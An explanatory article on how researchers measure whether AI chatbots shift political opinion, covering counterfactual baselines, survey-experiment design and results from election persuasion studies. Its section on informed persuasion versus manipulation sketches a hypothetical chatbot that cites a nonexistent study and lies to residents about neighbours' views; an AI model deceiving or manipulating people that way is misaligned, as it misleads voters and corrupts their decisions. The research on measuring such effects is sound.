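# Measuring Whether AI Political Persuasion Shifts Opinion More Than Open Debate

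## What would it mean for AI to persuade more than open debate does?

AI political persuasion occurs when an exchange with an AI system, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, changes what a person thinks about a policy, party or candidate. A campaign may have instructed the chatbot to argue for its side, or the user may only have asked a question about politics and received an answer that leans one way. Both already happen outside the laboratory. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

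Researchers usually study this with experiments. Participants rate their attitude toward a political question or candidate from 0 to 100. Some then talk with a chatbot that argues for one position while the rest do something else, and afterwards everyone rates their attitude again. If the people who talked with the chatbot end up closer to the position it argued for than the others do, the chatbot moved opinion. But this doesn't show that the chatbot moved opinion more than ordinary politics would have. A canvasser might have shifted the same people just as far, and an opponent with a chance to reply might have undone the whole shift.

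Three claims each need their own evidence: that AI persuades, that it persuades more than people do, and that its advantage survives when the other side replies. People often quote evidence for the first claim as if it supported the third. In one-sided persuasion, only one position has an advocate. The persuadee (the person whose attitude the researcher measures) can object, but nobody makes the opposing case. In open debate, opposing positions have advocates who can answer each other, and the audience can hear both.

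### Treatment effects and counterfactuals

*10 Things You Need to Know About Causal Inference*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on politics and government, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's view that a cause is something that makes a difference compared with what would have happened without it. That alternative is called the counterfactual.

Take a voter who rates a proposed road charge at 62 after talking with a chatbot. Had she spent those ten minutes on something else, she would have given some other rating, say 55. The effect of the conversation on her is 62 − 55 = 7. In the notation that statisticians use, the effect on person *i* is

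τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

where Yᵢ(1) is her rating with the conversation and Yᵢ(0) her rating without it. The trouble is that nobody can ever observe the 55. She either had the conversation or she didn't. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and no amount of data on one person gets round it.

Averages get around this problem. The average of many such differences equals the average rating if everyone had the conversation minus the average rating if nobody did. A researcher can estimate those two averages from two separate groups of people, provided that people are assigned to the groups at random. Without random assignment the comparison would mislead, because people who seek out a political chatbot may be younger, keener on politics or already half convinced, and their attitudes would differ from other people's with or without the chatbot. As EGAP's *10 Strategies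 for Figuring out whether X Causes Y* explains, random assignment removes any systematic link between who gets the treatment and what those people were like beforehand. The two groups don't need to be identical, because the remaining differences are due to chance and matter less as the groups grow.

The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to a conversation or message and people randomly assigned to a comparison condition. When researchers measure attitudes on a 0–100 scale, they report the effect in percentage points (pp), though the choice of scale and statistical model raises its own problems.

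That definition does not specify the comparison condition, which is the source of much of the confusion about AI persuasion. Tappin's mid-2026 essay, *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, uses an example from medicine. The same drug can look beneficial against a placebo and useless, or even harmful, against the treatment doctors already prescribe. A chatbot's persuasive effect likewise depends on what it is compared with. Tappin does not think any counterfactual is correct in itself, since different ones serve different purposes. But finding out how chatbots affect a society requires comparing them with whatever people would otherwise have been doing.

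### Three comparisons and the excess effect

The easiest comparison is between AI persuasion and no political message. People in the comparison group often have a conversation of similar length with an AI about something neutral, so that the novelty of talking to a machine cannot explain the result. This set-up is called an active control. The comparison tests whether AI persuades at all, which is a low bar because most competent appeals will have more effect than no message. But it is the right comparison for voters whom no campaign would otherwise have contacted.

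A harder comparison sets AI against a human advocate, with no opponent in either case and the same issue, side and medium. A passer-by, a professional canvasser and a champion debater may produce different results, so "more persuasive than people" means little without saying which people. Speed also affects the comparison, because a chatbot can write several paragraphs in a second. Slowing it to a typist's pace makes for a more even contest of argument, but a campaign that wanted votes would have no reason to slow it. Testing at full speed shows whether AI has an advantage in practice, and repeating the test at the slower pace helps explain where that advantage comes from.

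Testing persuasion in open debate requires putting the AI, or a human, in a discussion where the other side replies. The political scientist Druckman, in a framework for organising research on persuasion, lists competition as part of the setting, along with factors such as time and culture. A result from a setting without competition may not hold in one with it, and it is hard to predict which way it would change. If an AI persuades people by making many claims that they have no time to check, an opponent who refutes the weak ones should make it less persuasive. But if it persuades them by having a ready answer to every objection, an opponent who raises more objections might even make it more persuasive.

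A single quantity covers all three cases. The excess effect is the part of an AI persuader's effect that remains after subtracting what a specified alternative would have produced:

**E = effect(AI) − effect(alternative)**

When the alternative is silence, its effect is zero by definition, so E is the ordinary treatment effect. When the alternative is a human advocate, E is the AI's effect minus the human's. In a debate, E is the effect of the debate with the AI in one seat minus the effect of the same debate with a human in that seat. E is negative if the human does better.

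In an invented example, a town is about to vote on a charge for driving into the centre. A researcher randomly assigns 5,000 residents to five groups of 1,000 and afterwards measures their support for the charge on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the group did | Average support afterwards | Effect, relative to the neutral chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chatted with an AI about gardening | 50 | 0 |
| Talked with an AI that argued for the charge | 60 | +10 pp |
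| Talked with a human who argued for the charge | 57 | +7 pp |
| Followed a debate: human for, human against | 52 | +2 pp |
| Followed a debate: AI for, the same human against | 52 | +2 pp |

E is 10 − 0 = 10 pp against no message, 10 − 7 = 3 pp against the human advocate, and 2 − 2 = 0 pp in the debate. A newspaper could truthfully report any of these, and readers would form quite different ideas of the chatbot depending on which one they saw. The figures are invented, and real ones might not fall from row to row. The excess of zero in the debate means that the AI did as well for its side as the human it replaced, not that it failed to persuade anyone.

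If two persuaders tie, a researcher needs the gardening group to tell whether both moved opinion equally or neither moved it at all. The group isn't needed to calculate the difference between the persuaders, because its score cancels out: (60 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 60 − 57.

For a whole electorate the true alternative is a mixture. Suppose that, of the residents who hear the campaign's chatbot, half would otherwise have heard nothing. Another 30% would have talked with a human canvasser, and the remaining 20% would have heard a human make the same case in a debate, where the chatbot now takes that person's place. If all of them respond alike, the average excess is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.9 pp. With other shares the answer moves anywhere between 0 and 10, and the chatbot hasn't changed at all. These shares are also what nobody knows well. Hackenburg and colleagues name the question of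 how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion, or displaces nothing, as work still to do, and Tappin asks for the same evidence. (How many people would agree to the conversation in the first place is a further unknown.)

### Why "AI against a balanced debate" is a poor test

A more direct test seems to be to have half the participants talk with an AI that argues for the road charge, have the other half follow a balanced debate about it, and compare how far each group's opinion moves. In the invented town, the AI group ends at 60 and the debate group at 52, so AI appears to be more persuasive by 8 percentage points.

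The trouble is that a balanced debate pushes in no set direction. In this town the side in favour came out slightly ahead. With other speakers, or on another question, the side against might have, and over many balanced debates the average movement towards either side should be close to nothing. A one-sided advocate pushes one way by design. Almost any advocate who has an effect will therefore appear to beat debate. The human advocate in the table does it too, by 57 to 52, and a leaflet that raised support by 3 pp would come out a point ahead. The apparent victory splits into two parts:

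60 − 52 = (60 − 57) + (57 − 52) = 3 + 5.

Three points come from using an AI instead of a human, and five come from having no opponent. A human advocate without an opponent would also have gained those five.

The average change in opinion also misses most of what a debate does. If 400 of the 1,000 people who follow a debate move up by ten points and another 400 move down by ten, the average change is zero, although four in five people changed their position. EGAP gives an extreme case in which a treatment affects every man in one direction and every woman equally in the other. In a group with as many women as men, the average effect is zero even though everyone is affected. Effects can also cancel out in campaigns. *Messages Received* (Bartels 1993), an analysis of news exposure during the 1980 US presidential race, concluded that many media effects made no difference to the result, partly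 because similar effects for both candidates cancelled out. Because a debate has advocates on both sides and the average measures only net movement towards one of them, an average change near zero doesn't show that the debate had little effect.

The better test keeps the debate and replaces one of its human advocates with an AI. The opponent, the issue and the kind of audience stay the same, so whatever changes in the outcome comes from the replacement. (Putting an AI on both sides would be a separate experiment, about what becomes of debate once each camp has the same tool.)

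One objection with some merit is that the worry was perhaps always that people would stop following debates and talk to a partisan chatbot instead, hearing one side where they used to hear two, and not that AI would win debates. For those people, 60 against 52 is the right comparison, and the 8 pp difference is real. But most of it comes from no longer hearing the opponent, and that effect would be much the same if they gave up debates for a persuasive human partisan. The 8 pp measures the effect of one-sided political information, and it overstates AI's own persuasive power by more than a factor of two.

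### Informed persuasion or manipulation

Even if researchers established an excess effect, in debate and against good human advocates, it would still be unclear whether anyone should mind, because the effect would not show how the AI persuaded people. The AI could have used informed persuasion, which gives people accurate and relevant reasons they can examine and reject, or manipulation, which gets around their reasoning through deception, concealment, pressure or other means. Philosophers dispute the exact boundary between the two, but clear cases are easy to construct.

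Two chatbots in the same town could each raise support for the charge from 50 to 60. One accurately describes what happened to traffic when the town tried the charge for a month, admits that shift workers would pay more, and answers questions. The other cites a hospital study that does not exist and falsely tells each resident that most of the neighbours now support the charge. Both would produce the second row of the table, with an excess of 10 pp over silence and 3 pp over the human advocate. No analysis of the attitude scores could distinguish the two chatbots, so someone has to read the conversations and check the claims.

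A bigger shift also does not make it more likely that the AI manipulated people. Tappin points out that a chatbot which got voters to switch parties with accurate information and reasonable arguments would not obviously be doing harm. Conversely, a chatbot can lie to a thousand people without convincing any of them. For this reason, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how readily a model resorts to manipulative tactics (propensity) from how well those tactics work (efficacy).

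An AI's method of persuasion, like the size of the opinion shift it produces, needs to be compared with the alternatives. Tappin notes that ordinary political advertising is full of spin and selective evidence. A chatbot that sometimes misleads might leave voters better informed than the advertisement they would otherwise have seen, though worse informed than an honest canvasser would.

This difficulty already affects European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use "manipulative or deceptive techniques" to cause "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's global turnover. Yet Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that defines "otherwise". It might mean no AI, a different version of the same AI, or the other sources the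 person could have consulted. A regulator investigating the chatbot with the invented hospital study would have to choose one of these baselines, and that choice could determine whether the same conversations count as decisive or as making almost no difference.

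## How is a change of political opinion measured?

The road-charge example assumed that the researcher already knew each group's average support. Researchers find those averages by running a survey experiment, which is an experiment inside a survey (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*). A typical one on AI persuasion has six steps, and Hackenburg and colleagues followed all of them.

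1. **Recruit.** The researcher invites people, usually from an online panel whose members take surveys for money. Hackenburg and colleagues used a panel called Prolific and paid about £12 an hour.
2. **Record the attitude.** Each person rates a policy statement from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged three such ratings, so that one careless answer would count for less.
3. **Randomise.** Software assigns each person to a condition. Here it did so at the moment the person arrived, because a human persuader had to be online and free to talk.
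4. **Hold the conversation.** The persuader argues for the statement, or the control group chats about something neutral. These conversations ran for two to ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second.
5. **Record the attitude again**, with the same questions.
6. **Compare** the treated group with the control group.

The last step is needed because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. They reconsider, misread a question the first time, or put the slider in a slightly different place.

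### What the first answer adds

Some experiments skip step 2 and measure the attitude only at the end, which researchers call a post-only design. A pre–post design includes both measurements. Six invented residents of the road-charge town illustrate the difference.

| Resident | Talked with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | persuasive chatbot | 30 | 42 |
| B | persuasive chatbot | 50 | 56 |
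| C | persuasive chatbot | 70 | 76 |
| D | neutral chatbot | 20 | 22 |
| E | neutral chatbot | 40 | 41 |
| F | neutral chatbot | 60 | 60 |

Afterwards the treated residents average 58 and the control residents 41, a gap of 17 points. But the treated residents happened to start 10 points higher, so most of that gap was there before anyone said a word. Researchers usually correct for this with a regression:

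post = a + b·treated + c·pre + error

Here "treated" is 1 for people who talked with the persuasive chatbot and 0 for the others, and "error" is what the rest of the equation doesn't explain. Fitting the line to the table gives a = 5, b = 8 and c = 0.9. The treatment effect is b, so the chatbot raised support by 8 pp. Subtracting the part of the 17-point gap that the head start predicts gives the same number: 17 − 0.9 × 10 = 8.

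Subtracting each person's first answer from the second would give 7 instead, because the treated group rose by 8 and the control group by 1. That method assumes that a 10-point difference in first answers remains 10 points in the second answers. In this table it shrinks to 9, as often happens when people whose first answer was extreme give a milder one the second time.

With thousands of participants, random assignment gives the groups nearly the same average attitudes at the start, so all three methods give nearly the same answer. The first measurement then mainly adds precision, because most of the spread in final attitudes comes from disagreements that existed before the experiment. Suppose final attitudes have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 with the first answers. Accounting for the first answers reduces the standard deviation to 25 ×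 √(1 − 0.8²) = 15 points, and the uncertainty around the effect falls by the same 40%.

### What it costs

Asking people their opinion before the persuasion attempt may change the answer they give afterward. The first question may get them thinking about the issue before the persuader does (priming), reveal what the study is about, or make them reluctant to contradict themselves. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no significant sign of such distortion in six experiments and recommended measuring the attitude twice whenever possible, advice that many political scientists took.

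*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports a much larger test, which ran six well-known experiments on 13,163 US adults and randomly varied whether people answered the outcome question once or twice. Asking twice shrank the treatment effects by 20% on average (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). It also cut the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by a median of 49%. In three of the six experiments, each person saw both versions of a question, which improves precision more than a chatbot study can. In the other three, which resemble a chatbot study, the standard error fell by 31–48%.

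Jordan and colleagues think the precision gained by measuring opinion before as well as after persuasion is usually worth some shrinkage in the estimated effect, and for small effects it clearly is. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 25, a post-only estimate has a standard error of about 1.1 pp, which a first measurement might reduce to 0.7. Suppose the first measurement also shrinks the estimated effect by a fifth. A true effect of 2 pp would then be understated by 0.4 pp, about as much as the standard error falls, and the combined error would still be smaller than with a post-only design. A true effect of 10 pp would be understated by 2 pp, which far outweighs the gain in precision. A pre–post design may therefore noticeably understate the effect of a very persuasive chatbot. It should do less harm to a comparison between persuaders, since effects of 10 and 7 pp would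 shrink to 8 and 5.6 and stay in the same order.

Jordan and colleagues tested short texts and changes of wording, so it is uncertain whether measured effects would shrink by the same fifth in a long conversation. Their evidence on the cause of the shrinkage is also tentative. Among people whose answers changed, half said afterwards that their view had stayed the same, which suggests that many had forgotten their first answer. The shrinkage was concentrated among people who correctly said whether their answer had changed, as one would expect if people were trying to be consistent. But they were asked this after the treatment, which affected who answered correctly, so the pattern could be partly an artefact. The usual precaution of putting more questions between the two measurements did not help, and if anything the effects shrank very slightly more.

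Giving everyone both conditions, one after the other, would require even fewer participants. This within-subject design suits a change in question wording better than it suits persuasion, because an argument heard in the first round can still affect answers in the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging the two rounds gives the true effect plus half the difference between the two orders' carryover into round two. Suppose a chatbot raises support by 8 pp, and 5 of those points persist through a later control chat about gardening. If the reverse order carries nothing over, the averaged estimate is 8 − 2.5 = 5.5 pp. Liu and Zhang also warn against relying on a statistical test that finds no carryover, since such tests often miss carryover large enough to matter.

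### When one persuader holds many conversations

Human persuaders are expensive, so each one talks to many people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 19 professional canvassers held 975 conversations about policy. These conversations are not independent evidence about canvassers, because a gifted canvasser gets better results across all fifty or so of their conversations.

Suppose that canvassers differ in skill with a standard deviation of 5 pp. The average of 20 canvassers then has an uncertainty of 5/√20 ≈ 1.1 pp just from which 20 the researcher hired. Hiring more canvassers is the only way to reduce this uncertainty, however many conversations the original 20 have.

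Persuadees repeat too. In the same study a person could return for several sessions on different issues, and someone who tends to give high ratings will do so every time. The remedy is a mixed-effects model, which adds a term for each persuader and a term for each persuadee to the regression:

post = a + b·condition + c·pre + persuader + persuadee + error

The model estimates how much persuaders and persuadees each vary, and widens the uncertainty around b accordingly. Statisticians call the two terms crossed, because the same persuader meets many persuadees and the same persuadee may meet several persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues also included in the model the issue and the number of conversations the persuadee had already had. The correction for persuaders was small because human persuaders differed little in their study (by about 0.7 pp), which they could learn only by estimating the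 variation.

### Points, people, standard deviations and persuasion rates

Researchers report the size of an effect in at least four ways. The simplest is the difference in points on the 0–100 scale. Another is the difference in the percentage of people who support the policy. Cohen's *d* divides the difference in points by the standard deviation of attitudes, which allows comparison between studies that use different scales. The persuasion rate, popularised by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, estimates the share of people a message won over among those who would not have supported its position otherwise.

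The table below shows one invented result in all four forms. Attitudes initially follow a bell curve centred on 50, a chatbot moves everyone up by 10 points, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter. The two columns differ only in the initial spread of opinions.

| Measure | Standard deviation 25 | Standard deviation 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the 0–100 scale | 10 | 10 |
| Cohen's *d* | 0.40 | 0.67 |
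| Rise in share of supporters | 15.5 pp | 24.8 pp |
| Persuasion rate | 31% | 49.5% |

Cohen's *d* is easy to inflate by using the wrong standard deviation. Researchers should divide the effect by the standard deviation of the attitudes themselves. If a chatbot shifts attitudes by 10 points on average and their standard deviation is 25 points, *d* is 0.40. Dividing by the standard deviation of the regression residuals instead, say 15 points, gives 0.67 for the same shift.

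The full formula for the persuasion rate also allows for people who never received the message:

f = (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of supporters in the treated and control groups, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that received the message, and y_0 is the share who would support the policy without it. When nobody in the control group receives the message, y_C estimates y_0. Suppose a campaign invites people to chat, 60% of them accept, and support ends at 52% among those invited and 40% in the control group. The rate is 0.12/0.60 × 1/0.60 = 0.33, which means the chat persuaded about a third of the people who took part and would not otherwise have supported the policy. If everyone had accepted and support had ended at the same 52%, the rate would be 0.20.

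Average attitudes and the share of supporters show only net movement, and the persuasion rate does not count people whom the message drove away. Some studies therefore report how many initial opponents ended up in favour. That number must also be compared with a control group, because some opponents change sides even after a conversation about an unrelated topic such as gardening.

A 20-point effect in one study could be larger or smaller than a 10-point effect in another, though headlines often rank the 20 higher. The two can't be compared directly if the 20 is a rise in the percentage of people saying yes and the 10 is a movement on a 0–100 scale. If opinions follow a bell curve, raising support from 50% to 70% takes a shift of about 13 points on the scale when the standard deviation is 25, but only about 8 when it is 15. Without a bell curve, the relationship between the two measures is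 even less predictable. If a fifth of voters are at 48 and anyone above 50 counts as a yes, a 3-point shift moves all of them past 50 and raises support by 20 percentage points. If everyone is at 30 or 70, a 10-point shift leaves the percentage saying yes unchanged.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) report two measures from the same data that rank models differently. The first is agreement on a five-point scale. The second is a yes/no version that records any support as 1 and everything else, including indifference, as 0, so it counts a move from indifferent to mildly in favour but not one from strongly opposed to indifferent. On the minimum wage, xAI's Grok 4 was the least persuasive of four models on the five-point scale but more persuasive than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the yes/no version. A study that reports only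 one measure should at least give the standard deviation and the starting level of support, which allow an approximate conversion to the other.

### How many people an experiment needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

n per group ≈ 15.7σ²/δ²

where δ is the effect the researcher wants to be able to detect and σ is the standard deviation left after any adjustment for the first answer. The 15.7 builds in two conventions. If there is no effect, the study should wrongly report one no more than 5% of the time, and if the effect really is δ, the study should detect it 80% of the time. With σ = 15 and δ = 2 pp on the scale, the formula gives 15.7 × 225/4 ≈ 883 people per group. Without the first answer, σ would be 25 and the same study would need about 2,453.

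Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed. In the road-charge town, detecting the chatbot's 10 pp effect over a neutral chat would take 35 people per group. Detecting its 3 pp advantage over the human advocate would take 393, and an advantage of 1 pp would take about 3,530. A study that is more than large enough to show that AI persuades can therefore be much too small to show that it persuades more than people do. The formula also applies only to independent conversations, so a study needs more people if the same persuaders each hold several.

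Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations for each type of human persuader, the most that the panel, timetable and budget allowed, rather than using a formula to set the number. Measuring opinion beforehand can reduce the number of participants a study needs, but the expected reduction assumes that nobody leaves because of the first measurement, a condition that *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* stresses. A separate survey a week earlier could lose enough people to cancel some of the gain.

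### Answers given to please the researcher

Participants who guess what a study is about may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call the resulting distortion a demand effect. It seems an obvious danger here, since participants can easily guess which answer is expected after a chatbot has praised a road charge for 15 minutes.

The best-known test in political science found little evidence that survey respondents change their answers to confirm what researchers expect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five established experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told a random subset the hypothesis. If respondents try to help, treatment effects should be larger among those who know the hypothesis. They were not, even though the respondents who had been told were better at identifying it later. Mummolo and Peterson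 then offered some respondents 25 cents for confirming the hypothesis. The payment raised one effect by 14 pp and another by about 5 pp on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, but made no difference in a more representative sample. Their most pessimistic estimate is that, without payment, demand effects add 2–3 pp to a treatment effect of about 18 pp.

*Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, relays the suggestion that the only reason respondents don't give researchers the answers they want is that they are barely reading. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support this, since many respondents could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it. If inattention protects ordinary surveys, a chatbot study has less protection, because its participants have to read and reply for several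 turns.

Another approach is to cause the problem on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) signalled to some participants that the researchers hoped for high responses and to others that they hoped for low ones. They reasoned that honest behaviour should lie between the two. In the 2018 version of the paper, the bounds average 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks, which is a little over 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The tasks were mostly games from behavioural economics, so the conversion is only a rough guide to political attitudes, but it is close to Mummolo and Peterson's worst case.

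A three-point experimenter demand effect would matter much more to a finding that a chatbot moved opinion by 2 points than to a finding of 10. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, strong pressure from the researcher never erased or reversed a real effect, but in larger online samples it produced effects where none existed. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough and that researchers can use bounds where doubts remain.

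Comparing two persuaders removes much of the problem. If politeness adds 2 percentage points to the measured effect of any persuasive conversation, it raises the AI's and the human's effects equally, so the difference between them is unchanged. But if people feel more obliged to humour a human than a machine, the human's effect would be inflated more. Hackenburg and colleagues reduced that risk by not telling participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

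### The control group and the people who leave

Studies use different kinds of control group. Chen and colleagues' control group watched a non-political video or, in some cases, looked at a blank page. Comparison with a placebo like this measures the effect of the whole experience of chatting, including its novelty and effort. An active control, such as a chat about gardening, removes those effects from the comparison. If a pleasant chat on any topic puts people in an agreeable mood and they rate everything higher, that increase will be counted as an effect of the argument in a study with a placebo. This may be acceptable for a campaign deciding whether to buy a chatbot, but not for a claim that AI argues well.

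A long conversation also makes some people drop out. If the people most annoyed by the persuader quit before the final question, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group was. Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies lost 5.0% and 4.3% of matched participants before the final answer, and fewer people dropped out of the AI and neutral conversations than out of the human ones.

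The economist David Lee devised a way to see how much damage this could do. Take 1,000 residents assigned to the chatbot and 1,000 to the human advocate. Of these, 960 and 920 finish, with average support of 60 and 57. The chatbot group has 40 extra finishers, people who would have quit had they been assigned to the human, and nobody knows which 40 they are. So the researcher tries both extremes:

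- Drop the 40 most supportive people from the chatbot group. If they averaged 96, the group's average falls to 58.4 and the AI's advantage to 1.4 pp.
- Drop the 40 least supportive. If they averaged 8, the average rises to 62.3 and the advantage to 5.3 pp.

Apart from ordinary chance error, the true advantage among people who would have finished either way lies between these Lee bounds. The method assumes that nobody who would have stayed with the human quits because of the chatbot. In this example, a 4-point difference in completion turns an estimate of 3 pp into a range from 1.4 to 5.3 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated such bounds for their main comparisons, and all the lower bounds on the AI's advantage were above zero.

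### Who takes part, which issues, and which outcome

Paid panels attract people who take surveys often. In Jordan and colleagues' study, the median Prolific member had completed dozens of surveys in the previous month, while the median member of AmeriSpeak, a panel that recruits by random sampling, had completed two. Some panels also have members who barely read the questions or who let an AI write their answers. Researchers screen for this with attention checks, and Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting. To find out whether a result depends on the panel, researchers have to repeat the experiment on other panels. When Jordan and colleagues did this, all six effects had the same direction in all three panels, though one effect was more than twice as large in the highest panel as in the lowest. None of these panels included people who refuse to take surveys, and weighting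 the results by age or education does not add them.

The choice of issues raises the same difficulty as the choice of canvassers. Chen and colleagues covered two issues, and the average effect of their chatbots on the yes/no outcome was 20 percentage points on one and 14 on the other. The effect on a third issue could fall well outside that range. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten issues, which is better, but elite debaters had picked them as the positions they expected to argue best. The statistical model also treats those ten issues as fixed, so its confidence intervals apply only to them. The remedy is to draw many issues at random from a list that nobody compiled with the result in mind, and to let the effect vary by issue in the statistical model.

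A researcher who measures several outcomes can report only the one that showed an effect. If a chatbot has no effect and the study records five unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is statistically significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A researcher can also choose between the five-point and yes/no versions of one question after seeing the data. Preregistration removes most of this freedom, because the researcher publishes the outcome and the analysis before collecting any data. Chen and colleagues preregistered the yes/no version. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the average of three ratings, but not the follow-up survey they ran months later.

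## How far does a conversation with a persuasive chatbot move political opinion?

In the largest experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot that argues for one side moved average attitudes by anything from about 1 to 16 points on a 0–100 scale. Much of that range comes from the subject under discussion and from how the researchers set up the chatbot. Two studies from December 2025 supply most of the evidence. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for candidates before three national elections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, covered hundreds of policy questions and varied the chatbot. (Hackenburg also led the 2026 contest between AI and human experts, which is a separate study.)

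### Three elections and a ballot measure

For the US experiment, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans in late August and early September 2024. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump) before and after talking with a chatbot that argued for one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual and to acknowledge the participant's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The Canadian and Polish experiments worked much the same way.

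In the three election experiments, Lin and colleagues compared people who talked with a chatbot promoting one candidate to people who talked with a chatbot promoting the rival. No control group discussed a neutral topic, so their main result is the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions.

| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
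| US: Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada: Carney or Poilievre | 766 | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland: Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 523 | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |

(The Canadian and Polish rows cover only people whose chatbot used the standard instructions.)

Each gap is the sum of two chatbots' effects, so the average effect of one chatbot is half the gap, or about 1.4 points in the US and 5 in Canada and Poland. The changes from first to second rating are consistent with this. In Canada, people moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking with his chatbot and 5.2 towards Poilievre after talking with his. In Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5.2 points towards its candidate. The 10-point gap in Canada is therefore comparable to an effect of about 5 points measured against a neutral chat.

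Press accounts differ on which American side moved further, but Trump's supporters probably did. In Lin and colleagues' regression, the gap widens by 0.8 points for each standard deviation closer to Trump that a person started, though the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.5 points and only just excludes zero. The gap would therefore be about 3.7 points for someone one standard deviation on Trump's side of the average and about 2.1 for someone equally far on Harris's side. Most of each gap should come from people who heard the chatbot they disagreed with, because committed supporters had little room to move towards their own candidate, and Scimex reports that their views strengthened only slightly. This fits with 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, which puts the movement of likely Trump voters towards Harris at 3.9 points. In Canada and Poland the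 gap did not reliably depend on where people started.

The American chatbots also tried to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the opponent's. On a 0–100 scale, Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting rose by 2.6 points after a conversation with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Harris supporters' rose by 2.4 after one with the pro-Harris chatbot. Neither chatbot measurably lowered the likelihood of voting among the opponent's supporters. More than half of the participants had already put their likelihood at 100, which left no room for an increase. Among the rest, the gap between the two chatbots was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters.

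The peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), an earlier version of Lin and colleagues' paper, contains a reasonable objection to the preference scale, which is that a partisan's move from 100 to 98 would not affect an election. Stated votes partly answer this. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to the pro-Trump one. The matching differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.5 for Trzaskowski. However, people may not vote as they say they will, and in experiments on other political actions, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no evidence that effects on attitudes and behaviour are correlated.

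Opinion moved much further on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic substances. This experiment had about 500 participants and included a control group for people with strong views. Strong opponents who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended 14.8 points more favourable than those in the control group (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters who talked to a chatbot arguing against it ended 5.6 points less favourable (2.3 to 8.9). People with views in between talked to one chatbot or the other, and the two groups ended 22.7 points apart, an average of about 11 per chatbot. The estimate for strong opponents is imprecise because there were only 99 of them.

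The most likely reason for the contrast with the presidential race is that few people had thought much about psychedelics, while nearly everyone had made up their mind about Trump. In the US experiment, the regression, which relies almost entirely on the first rating, accounts for 94% of the variation in final ratings, against about 79% in Canada and Poland and 49% among the in-between group in Massachusetts. The comparison is imperfect because the Massachusetts group excludes everyone with strong views. But it fits the comment David Rand, one of the senior researchers, made to Scientific American about the US result, that a couple of points is "not a huge effect".

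All these participants had agreed to take a survey and then talk politics with a chatbot, and one referee suspected that such people are more open to new arguments than the average voter. Voters may also trust a campaign's chatbot less. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued with people about economic misconceptions for three rounds and was less persuasive when they perceived it as partisan.

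### Size, training, instructions and personal data

Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the topic matters a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much the chatbot matters in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The procedure was much the same as in the 2026 study, with ratings before and after a conversation of up to ten turns. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee. The models moved attitudes by an average of 9.4 percentage points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

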